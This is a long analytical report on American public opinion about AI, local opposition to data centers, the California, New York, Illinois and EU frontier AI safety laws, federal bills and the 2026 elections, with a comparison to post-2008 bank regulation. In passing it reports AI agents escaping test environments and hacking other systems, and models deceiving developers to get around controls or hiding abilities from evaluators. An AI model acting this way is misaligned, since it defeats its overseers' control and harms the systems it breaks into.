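Job losses are the most common worry about AI. 商傳媒's *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on October 5, in which 84% of registered voters called AI a threat to American workers. Fewer said the same of competition from foreign workers (74%), large companies (73%) or illegal immigration (60%). Gallup found that 79% expect AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next ten years, up from 73% in 2025.

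Most of these job losses have not happened yet. Platformer's *Why the tech industry can't keep up with the AI backlash* (2026) notes that unemployment was steady at 4.3% in the spring. It also cites payroll data showing that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was shrinking by 3.8% a year. After 2008, by contrast, people were angry about damage they could already see. Public anger about AI could grow considerably if the expected losses arrive.

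Fear of losing control of AI is also common, but its size depends heavily on how pollsters ask about it:

- In the Quinnipiac poll, 73% were concerned that future systems could pose an existential threat to humanity.
- In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 62% worried that AI could get out of control and endanger humanity's future.
- In the ABC News poll, 33% saw a high risk of human extinction from the growth of AI.

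These answers are compatible, since a person who thinks AI has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe could be very concerned about it without calling the risk high. In the ABC News poll, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking into secure computer systems, a more familiar danger. Brian O'Neill, an associate dean at Quinnipiac, said Americans worry much more about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humanity.

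Creative work gets less attention in the polls. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026), a survey of 1,330 adults in February and March, 43% expected AI to have a negative impact on "movies, music, and other creative arts" over the next ten years, and 22% expected a positive one.

Concern about children is harder to isolate because Navigator grouped students' failure to develop skills with fake content and dependence on AI. 35% of respondents put that group among their top two concerns. The results do not suggest that being a parent makes people much more worried. Mothers were about as anxious as women in general (46% and 45%), and fathers were slightly less anxious than men in general (29% and 34%). Parents may still react strongly to a particular case of harm to a child.

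Jobs look like the strongest single grievance nationally. They came first in the Reuters/Ipsos comparison, and in Navigator's survey 49% of people who felt uneasy about their finances or the economy were more anxious than hopeful about AI, compared with 29% of those who felt confident. When Navigator had people choose two concerns, more picked safety and security (44%) than the economy (35%). But safety and security included scams, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons as well as AI threatening humanity, so we can't tell how many people chose that category because they feared losing control of AI.

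### How far do the parties disagree?

Democrats are more worried about AI than Republicans, but the difference varies greatly by question. The table adds results from YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) and from a September Navigator survey described in Boudreau's *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* (2026).

| View | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points | Poll |
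|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk that AI increases economic inequality | 66% | 36% | 30 | ABC News |
| Support limits on building data centers | 69% | 43% | 26 | Reuters/Ipsos |
| AI's risks are very serious | 53% | 29% | 24 | YouGov |
| AI is developing too quickly | 76% | 54% | 22 | AP-NORC |
| High risk of human extinction | 40% | 24% | 16 | ABC News |
| AI will harm the creative arts | 50% | 36% | 14 | Annenberg |
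| Want more regulation of AI | 74% | 61% | 13 | Navigator |
| Oppose a data center in their own community | 63% | 53% | 10 | Navigator |

The smallest gap in the table is on data centers in people's own communities. Many Republicans who would not limit data centers nationally don't want one nearby.

Neither party has a clear lead in public trust on AI yet. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. This meets one of Culpepper and Lee's conditions for a scandal to produce a law, which is that voters are not already split by party.

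But a partisan split may be developing. In a survey at the end of May, YouGov (2026) found that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly, a gap of only five points. AP-NORC found a gap of 22 points in September. Part of the difference may come from the pollsters' methods. It may also reflect Donald Trump's opposition to slowing AI down, since he called warnings about AI a "hoax" in September. Still, a third of Republicans told Reuters/Ipsos in October that the administration was not taking AI's risks seriously enough.

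### How residents can refuse a data center

Opposition to local data centers grew quickly in 2026. In Navigator's surveys it rose from 32% in December 2025 to 58% in September, and strong opposition doubled to 36%. Quinnipiac found an increase from 65% in March to 72% in September. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reports that 71% were opposed in March, including 48% strongly, while only 53% opposed a nuclear power plant in their area. Navigator's figures are probably lower partly because of how many people were undecided, so the trend within each pollster's results is better evidence than a comparison between pollsters.

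Gallup also asked opponents to explain their reasons in their own words. Half mentioned the resources data centers use, with 18% naming water and 18% energy. About a fifth mentioned effects on local life, such as traffic, and a similar share mentioned costs, including higher utility bills. Only a minority mentioned concerns about AI itself. Bills came up more often when Navigator offered a list of concerns, with 44% choosing energy use and higher utility costs. Platformer says complaints about water have often been exaggerated, but that higher electricity bills, tax breaks and constant low-frequency noise are real problems.

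These local complaints matter because local governments control what developers can build. A large data center usually needs land zoned for industry. If the site is farmland, the developer must ask a town council or county board to rezone it or grant a special permit. The board holds a public hearing where residents can speak, then votes. A few hundred votes can decide a board election, so a few hundred angry residents are a serious threat to its members. If the board approves the project anyway, opponents can sue, and the developer may have to keep paying for the land during the lawsuit. Residents have much less power where the zoning already allows a data center.

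Residents near a proposed data center have two advantages that the banks had after 2008. They are a small group with a lot to lose, and delay helps them, because the developer cannot use the data center until it is built.

Opposition has also reached state governments. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) counted more than 300 state bills on data centers in the first six weeks of the year, and proposals for statewide moratoriums (temporary bans) in 14 states. Maine came within one House vote of passing a moratorium. New York has since imposed the first statewide moratorium on the largest kind of new data center, according to Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026).

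### How much has the opposition stopped?

Data Center Watch, the source of the most widely quoted figures, counted 48 projects worth $156 billion that local opposition blocked or delayed in 2025, and at least 75 worth about $130 billion in the first three months of 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that the number of active opposition groups rose from 396 to 833 over the same three months. For the second quarter, TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) gives 45 projects worth $68 billion. If no project appears in both quarters, the half-year total is at least 120 projects worth about $198 billion.

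Entrepreneur reported a much lower figure for the first quarter, a record 20 cancellations. This is probably the count by the research service Heatmap Pro that Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026) also describes as a record. Both 75 and 20 can be right, because delayed projects are not counted as cancellations. Some headlines ignore this difference. *Local opposition blocked $68 billion worth of data center projects* (Uko, 2026) describes the whole second-quarter total as blocked, although it includes delays.

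Most of the money may be in projects that were delayed rather than blocked. According to Data Center Watch's first report, *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, opponents blocked $18 billion of projects over two years and delayed another $46 billion. If the blocked share was still 28% in the first half of 2026, opponents blocked about $56 billion of projects in those six months and delayed about $142 billion. A delay might last a few months or several years.

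It is also hard to know how many of these projects would have gone ahead on time without opposition. *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026) describes an estimate by the research firm Sightline Climate that 30% to 50% of the 140 data centers due to open in 2026 would be late. Shortages of power and grid equipment were part of the reason. A developer that can't get electricity until 2028 loses little if a council takes another year to approve its site.

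Data Center Watch, a project of 10a Labs, helps clients assess political risks to large data centers, so it benefits commercially from alarming totals. But its count of blocked projects could also understate the effect of opposition. Some local governments now restrict data centers before anyone proposes one, and the count does not include projects that developers never propose.

The industry is growing fast, even on a generous reading of these figures. Uko reports that total investment in data centers is still rising. According to Industrial Info Resources' *Data Center Capex Grows in U.S., But Some Cracks Start to Appear*, four large technology companies have increased their spending plans.

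### Does refusing a site make AI safer?

Blocking a data center spares its neighbours the noise and the demand on their power grid. It reduces the danger from AI models only if the developer ends up with less computing power and so trains less capable models or trains them later. If the developer builds in another county, people there get the noise, and the model is the same. If it builds abroad, American regulators may also have more trouble supervising it.

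Developers can also choose what to cut when computing power is short. Suppose a company plans ten identical data centers, needing three to train its next model and seven to serve customers. If residents block two and the company can't replace them, it can still train the model on schedule with three and serve customers with the other five by raising prices or limiting use. The shortage would have to be far worse to force the company to postpone the training.

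Enough refusals could still slow the whole industry. Morgan Stanley analysts, quoted by Axios, wrote that "public pushback is emerging as a binding constraint". Pushback can constrain a developer that wants a particular site, but as a limit on AI it would do poorly on the four tests, because moratoriums are temporary and most refusals leave the developer free to build elsewhere.

Nuclear power is a more encouraging precedent for opponents. Axios' *How the AI backlash could cost investors* notes that public protest helped to slow its adoption. But much of the danger from a reactor is to the people near it, so residents who stop one protect themselves. Stopping a data center doesn't protect residents in this way, because a model trained in another state can be used against them just as easily.

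Slower construction could give governments and researchers more time to prepare, which helps if they use it. The opposition groups, which are already organised and which local politicians fear, might also support safety laws. But most of their members joined to keep their bills down and protect their water and surroundings, and companies can meet many of those demands without changing their models. According to Platformer, technology companies have begun offering to cover increases in electricity rates and to pay for the infrastructure their data centers need. Such an offer may satisfy a town and get the data center built, but it does not require the developer to test its models or delay a dangerous one.

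## Do the AI safety laws passed so far bind developers, and did public anger produce them?

The AI safety laws passed so far constrain the largest developers only weakly. Three American states require these companies to publish safety plans, follow them and report serious incidents, and the companies were already doing much of this. The European Union can take a dangerous model off the market, but it gained that power only in August 2026 and is still preparing its first big cases. Expert groups did more than angry voters to produce these laws. Public anger may have strengthened the proposals now before Congress, but none has passed.

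### What California's law requires

California's SB 53, listed in AGORA's database of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), has been in force since January 2026. Its heaviest duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each of these companies must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage, because a model helped someone make a weapon, committed a serious crime without supervision or escaped its developer's control.

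The Legislature found that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" the frameworks, but a developer must now follow its framework or face a fine. It must also report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. It must regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models it uses internally, and it may not punish safety staff who report a catastrophic danger.

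Each company writes its own framework, so it decides how strict the limit is. Suppose a company's framework rules out releasing any model that gives expert help with biological weapons, and its new model gives that help. If the company releases the model anyway, California can fine it. But the company could first rewrite the framework to allow the release with extra monitoring. The release would then no longer break the law, and the company would have 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. The Volcker rule has had a similar weakness since 2019, when regulators began to rely on limits that banks set themselves.

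The definition of an incident is also narrow. Apart from death, injury or catastrophic damage, it covers only a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that makes a catastrophe much more likely. OpenAI may therefore not have had to report the July incident in which its agents hacked Hugging Face.

The threshold of 10^26 operations leaves a larger gap. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less computing than that, including some that advanced the frontier. Anthropic's count includes the later stages of training, according to a company clarification relayed on LessWrong (backslashN, *backslashN's Shortform*, 2026). California counts those stages too, so its law probably did not require safety reports for most of Anthropic's 2026 releases.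 Anthropic publishes such reports anyway. But as training becomes more efficient, the law will cover fewer of the most capable models unless the Legislature changes the threshold. From 2027, a state department must recommend each year whether to change it.

California's Office of Emergency Services receives the reports, and only the attorney general can sue. No state official routinely inspects the companies the way examiners inspect banks.

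### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It covers the same companies and imposes similar duties, but gives them only 72 hours to report an incident. It also creates an office in the Department of Financial Services with the power to write further rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's briefing. This may be the most important part of the act, since the office could require more of developers without a new law, though it could also do very little.

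Illinois's SB 315 is the first American law to require independent safety audits. Each large developer must hire an outside auditor every year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The law takes effect on the same day as New York's, but according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the duties to have a framework and an audit begin only in January 2028.

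The auditor will check whether a company has followed its own standards, not whether those standards are good enough, according to *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026). The company also chooses and pays the auditor, as Enron did. But a yearly outside audit would be new for most developers, so it is the state requirement most likely to change what they do.

Legislators estimate that the three states make up roughly 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026). A developer is unlikely to run one safety programme for them and another for the rest of the country, so Davis Wright Tremaine calls the three laws a de facto national standard.

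### The European Union's powers

The EU's AI Act goes further. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to test them, assess and reduce their risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations belongs in this group. That is a tenth of the American threshold, so the act probably covers many models that California's law does not.

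Enforcement began on August 2, 2026. The European Commission can now demand documents, test a model itself, order the developer to reduce a risk, and restrict the model's sale or withdraw it from the market. No American state has given its regulators the power to restrict the sale of a frontier model or withdraw it from the market.

Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI. Both had disclosed that AI agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the act does not apply, because it exempts research and testing before a model is released. If they are right, the EU has little power over an accident inside a laboratory. California's law is weaker overall but requires developers to assess the risks of using their models internally.

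### What a breach costs

California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $185 million a day, according to a securities filing that Fortune reported. The table shows how long revenue at that rate would take to equal each fine.

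| Maximum fine | Amount | Time to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| California, or a first violation in New York or Illinois | $1 million | 8 minutes |
| Later violation in New York or Illinois | $3 million | 23 minutes |
| EU, on a year's revenue at the rate of late 2025 | $168 million | 22 hours |
| EU, on a year's revenue at the rate of late 2026 | $2.04 billion | 11 days |

The two EU figures differ so much because Anthropic's revenue was only $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025. The EU bases fines on the previous year's turnover, so a fine imposed in 2026 would be nearer the lower figure. When a company is growing this quickly, even a fine scaled to its turnover is small relative to its size when it is imposed.

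The state fines alone are too small to deter anyone. A developer may worry more about a lawsuit that publicly accuses it of breaking its own safety promises, especially if it is selling shares or seeking government contracts.

| Law | In force? | Covers frontier developers? | Changes what they do? | Has lasted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Yes, but not all their models | A little | Too early |
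| New York RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Yes, but not all their models | Probably a little | Too early |
| Illinois SB 315 | From January 2027, audits from 2028 | Yes | Probably, through audits | Too early |
| EU AI Act | Yes, with full enforcement since August 2026 | Yes, though perhaps not before release | Somewhat, but no major case has tested it | Too early |

No law can pass the fourth test yet, because public attention to AI is still rising.

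### How the bills lost their strongest parts

California's first attempt was much stricter. SB 1047, written by state senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, be able to shut a model down completely and undergo outside audits. For the most serious violations, fines could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first violation and 30% for later ones.

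OpenAI, Google, Meta and several venture capital firms opposed SB 1047, as did some California Democrats in Congress. Anthropic asked for changes, got many of them, and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, arguing that it judged models by their size and cost rather than by how people used them.

Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice, and their report emphasised transparency. Wiener rewrote SB 53 to follow the report, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. One version would have required audits from 2030, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, but the final law does not require them. Several trade associations opposed the bill or demanded amendments, but they had many objections and may not have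 caused the removal of the audit requirement.

New York's Legislature also passed a stronger bill than the one that became law. The June 2025 version of the RAISE Act would have barred developers from releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after its sponsors agreed to replace much of the text with language from California's law. Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* attributes the changes to pressure from the technology industry. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendments also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and from $30 million to $3 million for repeat violations.

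Removing the ban on dangerous releases mattered more than reducing the fines, since even $10 million is little money to a large developer. The industry's argument for matching California's text was reasonable, because one set of rules is easier to follow than two. But New York could have matched California's reporting rules and still kept the ban.

In late 2023, France, Germany and Italy argued that the EU's AI Act should subject general-purpose models only to voluntary codes, partly to protect domestic start-ups such as the French developer Mistral. The final act kept binding duties but reserved the heaviest for the most capable models. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the rules on "high-risk" uses of AI, such as in hiring and lending, by up to 16 months, but left the timing of the duties on frontier models unchanged. European and American companies had asked for more time,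 the US government had criticised the act, and the technical standards that companies needed were late.

Banks won many of their changes after Dodd-Frank passed, while agencies were writing the rules. The state AI laws leave much less to agency rulemaking, so developers did most of their lobbying before the governors signed.

### The fight over a federal law

Congress could override all three state laws, and developers have pressed it to do so. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That December President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week later.

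In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published the next preemption proposal. Their draft offered federal safety rules in exchange for a three-year ban on state laws about developing AI models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Industry, civil society and labour groups opposed it, the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Bullock, a researcher on AI law, called it the best federal safety framework yet proposed but thought the preemption clause would make it do more harm than good.

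Obernolte and Trahan introduced the core of the draft in July as the FRONTIER Act. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious proposals Congress had by early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

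| Proposal | Sponsors | Who would test models? | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Trahan (Democrat) | Independent organisations | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Independent organisations | Government approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act, a draft | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Federal safety standards, before internal use as well as release |

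The SAFE AI Act would also let the government limit how fast a developer's models improve and make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to other people. It would be the strictest of the three, but most of it would not take effect until 18 months after passage. None of the three would override stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable change in what is politically acceptable.

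Anthropic has taken more than one position. In October it circulated its own draft bill to lawmakers. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) called the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and warned that passing it could prevent stronger regulation later. A few weeks later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei, the company's chief executive, proposed much stricter principles, including outside evaluators inside each company and limits on the pace of development. The change may reflect the criticism, or the company may be more willing to support strict principles in an essay than in a bill that could pass.

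### The president's changing position

Until spring 2026 the Trump administration dismissed most concerns about AI safety and concentrated on stopping the states from regulating AI. Bullock dates the change to April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities.

The president has not settled on a position since then. On September 14 he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", but on September 29 he signed a safety accord with six companies at the White House. The accord created no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

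In early November Trump told reporters he didn't mind guardrails, but on November 19 he told foreign leaders that the United States opposed any robust regulation. His administration has still put some pressure on developers. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act's approval requirement would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. If so, developers may already be seeking the government's agreement before releasing a model, though a president can abandon an informal practice at any time.

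### What the 2026 elections showed

In the midterm elections, AI money went to both supporters and opponents of stricter regulation. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (groups that can spend unlimited sums on elections), wants light regulation and a single national law that overrides state laws. Its biggest donors are the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. Public First, another network, wants stronger safeguards, and its non-profit arm received $40 million from Anthropic. Two smaller groups, which drew support from technology workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors, attacked candidates they considered too close to the industry.

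Groups that wanted stricter rules spent $44.4 million, compared with $27.9 million from Leading the Future's side, according to *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026). *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) puts the combined total slightly higher, at $79 million across 68 seats. Much of the money for regulation came from a company that the regulation would cover, so this spending is a poor measure of public anger.

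The most expensive contest was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future, an industry group, spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who co-wrote the RAISE Act, a law the industry disliked. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

In November Democrats won both houses of Congress. Leading the Future backed Republicans in three competitive races and lost all three. It spent the most on Darline Graham, a Senate candidate in South Carolina whose opponent called her "Data Center Darline". The two smaller groups together targeted ten candidates, all of whom lost.

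Party explains most of these results better than AI does. Public First's leading Democratic candidates won, while most of its Republicans lost. The Democrat also won in Florida's 25th district, where the groups reversed their usual roles. Leading the Future backed the winner, Jared Moskowitz, and Public First backed the Republican, Scott Singer. Gage also warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from that of a Democratic wave that flipped more than 40 House seats.

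An NBC exit poll gives better evidence that voters cared, with 56% saying AI and data centers were a crucial or major factor in their vote. This contrasts with the September poll, in which AI came last of 13 issues, but a voter can call many things a major factor. The question also covered data centers, which voters rejected in 40 of 41 local ballot measures that day.

The elections may still affect legislation by making politicians less afraid of the industry's money. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) argues that the cryptocurrency industry's influence in Congress rests largely on that fear, and that its election losses have weakened that influence. AI companies had hoped for the same influence. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Wiener, who wrote both California bills, won a House seat, so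 Congress will gain the kind of persistent advocate that Culpepper and Lee consider necessary.

### Restraint without a law

Developers have sometimes restrained themselves more than any law required. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, Reuters reported. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The delay probably cost the company far more than a state fine would have. California's law may have played a small part, since the state could have fined OpenAI if the release had broken OpenAI's published framework. But the standards were the company's own, and it could lower them if a competitor got ahead.

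The White House accord goes further. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by December 31, with further deadlines in January for control standards and board reviews. If they do, audits will start about a year before Illinois requires them. A company that misses the deadline will face criticism but no legal penalty.

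Voluntary access also lets the company decide what the public learns. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that the evaluators could share their main conclusions about risk freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping competitors. This is a sensible reason, but the redactions leave outsiders unable to check the conclusions. SB 53 also allows redactions, though a developer must explain them and keep the full document for five years.

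Some researchers at the companies want to go further. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that developers adopt common limits on their models' capabilities, and that no developer cross a limit until it can understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan welcomed the idea but pointed out problems with Pachocki's proposed way of measuring capability. Such a promise would be hard to keep if only some developers made it.

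None of these measures is binding, because each company can change its mind. But they do show that companies can delay a model or admit outside evaluators, which weakens the argument that requiring this would be impractical.

### What produced the laws?

The timing of the state laws counts against public anger as their main cause. Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and Hochul signed the RAISE Act that December. In December, only 7% of Americans polled by Navigator said AI should be among the government's top five priorities. The share was still 11% in August 2026, after Illinois had passed its law.

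Experts and advocacy groups had more to do with SB 53 than public anger did. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists three advocacy groups, Encode Justice, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action, as the bill's sponsors and records Anthropic's support. After his earlier bill, SB 1047, failed, Wiener based SB 53 on advice from the governor's own experts. Ziegler and Woolley similarly found that small expert groups had more success than expected in shaping the rules on derivatives after 2008.

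The companies' preferences also shaped the laws. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on requiring developers to publish and carry out safety frameworks, which the leading companies were already doing. The provisions that would have burdened them most, such as New York's ban on dangerous releases, were dropped. Culpepper would expect this when few voters are watching. *Illinois Nears Frontier AI Safety Law With Audit Mandate* (Varona 2026) reports that the Illinois House passed SB 315 unanimously. The bill's audit requirement shows that legislators could still add something new once most of the text was familiar.

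Public opinion may have helped indirectly. Large majorities already wanted more regulation, so legislators had little to lose by voting for it. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and legislators added the rules on general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Sudden attention to the technology contributed more to that addition than anger at its developers did.

Anger more plausibly influenced Congress. In June 2026 the leading federal proposal would have suspended state laws on developing AI models for three years. By December none of the three main proposals would have overridden a stronger state law. The share of voters making AI a priority nearly doubled between August and October. But legislators could also have been influenced by other events in the same months, including the Hugging Face hack, calls from industry leaders for a slowdown and an election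 that the president's party lost.

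## Is AI enough like banking for the comparison to hold?

AI is enough like banking for the comparison to show how companies could weaken a safety law, but it is a weaker guide to whether regulators could write a good one. Bank regulators had examiners and an agreed measure of safety, capital, while the institutions that oversee AI are new and have no agreed measure of danger. Most of the other differences also make binding limits on AI harder to achieve. The main exception is that supporters of AI regulation have far more money than the groups that took on the banks. People who want strict safety rules disagree about whether public anger will help them.

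### Will a backlash bring regulation?

Brookings' *The coming AI backlash will shape future regulation* (2025) treats backlash as a normal stage in the history of a technology, citing cars, television and the internet. In its account, advocates promise large benefits, problems accumulate, the public demands action, and policymakers respond with new rules. But a list of technologies that governments did regulate can't show how often backlash leads to regulation, and the internet is a weak example because Congress has never passed a general privacy law.

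Culpepper expects AI regulation to follow a crisis. In the April 2026 interview with Grossmann, he said that most voters on both left and right already want AI regulated but politicians are ignoring them, so this is latent opinion. The crisis could be a military AI system going out of control, or a crash after investors decide that companies like OpenAI will never earn back what they have spent. After that, he said, "you can bet you're going to get big AI regulation." His own research on FTX is a reason to be less certain, because that scandal had an obvious villain and still did not lead to strict rules.

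Anton Leicht, a policy researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, also expects AI to become a major political issue, but he thinks the resulting laws will be poor. His *Seductive Salience* argues that once voters care about AI, its politics will depend on their general mood. If unemployment rises for any reason, people will blame AI, and politicians will propose whatever fits their existing agendas. The journalist Jasmine Sun saw signs of this in Washington in March 2026. Her *AI populism's warning shots*, published on jasmi.news, describes unions, environmentalists and social conservatives each rushing to produce an AI plan. Leicht thinks rules for the most capable models need more precision than this kind of politics allows, so he wants companies and supporters of regulation to reach a compromise before most voters start paying attention.

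Others would rely on expert institutions. Nat Purser, an advocate at the non-profit Public Knowledge, argues in Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy* that Congress should fund an AI safety institute with the power to require evaluations of the most capable models. Experts have achieved a good deal without a mass movement. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* credits insiders with parts of President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, Britain's AI Security Institute and provisions of the EU's AI Act, but calls these gains fragile. President Trump revoked the executive order, while the EU law is still in force.

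The capital rules are the best precedent for letting experts set limits, because central bankers agreed on them with little public pressure. But those central bankers ran institutions that already had the power to give banks orders.

### What do the two industries have in common?

Both industries need technical rules that few voters can judge. Most people have no view on how much capital a bank should hold or how to test whether a model is hiding an ability from its evaluators. In both industries, a few companies have the expertise and the money to use it. Super PACs funded by the cryptocurrency and AI industries spent $250 million on the 2026 elections, according to White.

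AI companies, like banks, often support regulation in general while opposing particular rules. The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Discovering That the Public Hates It* gives an example from April 2026. OpenAI had just proposed a public wealth fund and a stronger safety net for workers but was supporting an Illinois bill that would shield it from liability for large-scale harm caused by its models. Anthropic opposed the bill.

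Congress would probably also leave the difficult decisions to an agency, as it did in Dodd-Frank. The agency would have to define which models count as dangerous, and AI companies could lobby over that definition as banks did over the definition of proprietary trading.

Both industries can also threaten to move abroad. Purser notes that when Singapore paused new data centers from 2019 to 2022, construction in the region continued. Microsoft, Google and Amazon have committed billions of dollars to Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. The threat is stronger against limits on data centers than against limits on sales, because a developer that trains its model in another country still has to obey American rules on what it may sell to American customers.

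### What is different?

The table gives the likely effect of each difference on the chance of binding safety limits.

| Difference from banking | Effect on the chance of binding limits | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Young institutions and no agreed measure of danger | Lowers it | Strong |
| Anger largely comes before a disaster | Lowers it for now | Moderate |
| No rescue with public money | Lowers it for now | Good for banking, untested for AI |
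| Rivalry with China | Lowers it, mainly for limits on the pace of development | Strong that politicians use the argument, weak that it decides votes |
| AI changes faster than agencies write rules | Lowers it | Strong |
| Well-funded supporters of regulation | Raises it | Strong on the money, weak on its effect |

Capital requirements are useful because capital absorbs losses whatever their cause. Regulators can make banks hold more of it without knowing whether the next crisis will start in mortgages or government bonds. AI has no comparable general protection. Better security against theft doesn't stop a model from deceiving its developer, and neither security nor honesty prevents a customer from using the model to design a pathogen.

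It is also hard to tell whether a safety rule has worked. Leicht, in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, compares AI with road safety, where campaigners can move from seat belts to car design to speed limits and check each time whether deaths have fallen. AI has no comparable measure of whether a catastrophe has become less likely. Lawmakers have used the amount of computing that goes into training a model as a substitute measure, but California's threshold probably missed most of the models Anthropic released in 2026.

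Bank regulators already had examiners and an agreed measure of capital before the 2008 crisis. These did not prevent it, but when regulators later wanted to be stricter, they could raise the capital requirement and had the staff to enforce it.

The US government had much less capacity to respond when Anthropic announced Mythos, its model with unusual hacking abilities, in April 2026. In ChinaTalk's *How AI becomes a political crisis*, Leicht says the administration overreacted because it had built no capacity to deal with such a model. Defenders got early access so they could fix their software before the public got the model. That makes sense for hacking, but it would do little about a model good at designing pathogens, because nobody could develop and stockpile vaccines against all of them in time.

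The timing of the anger matters too. By the time Congress wrote Dodd-Frank, millions of people had lost jobs or homes. Acting before a disaster would be better, but legislators would then have no agreed account of what went wrong and who was responsible. The failure of Silicon Valley Bank, which led to no new law, suggests that a near miss may not be enough. Leicht doubts that AI will provide many useful warnings, because he sees few ways for a model to do enough damage to frighten politicians into acting without causing a catastrophe. The reaction to Mythos and to OpenAI's agents hacking Hugging Face is some evidence against him, because both changed the political debate without killing anyone, though neither has yet led to a federal law.

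The bailouts were probably the strongest source of anger at banks, and AI companies have not needed one. A rescue also gives a government leverage, as when Congress attached pay limits to the bailout money. That could change. The legal scholar Aziz Huq writes in *An Effective AI Pushback Has to Go Beyond the Local* (Jacobin, 2026) that the companies building AI on the largest scale had run up more than $500 billion in debt by August, and will almost certainly demand help like the banks got if the boom fails.

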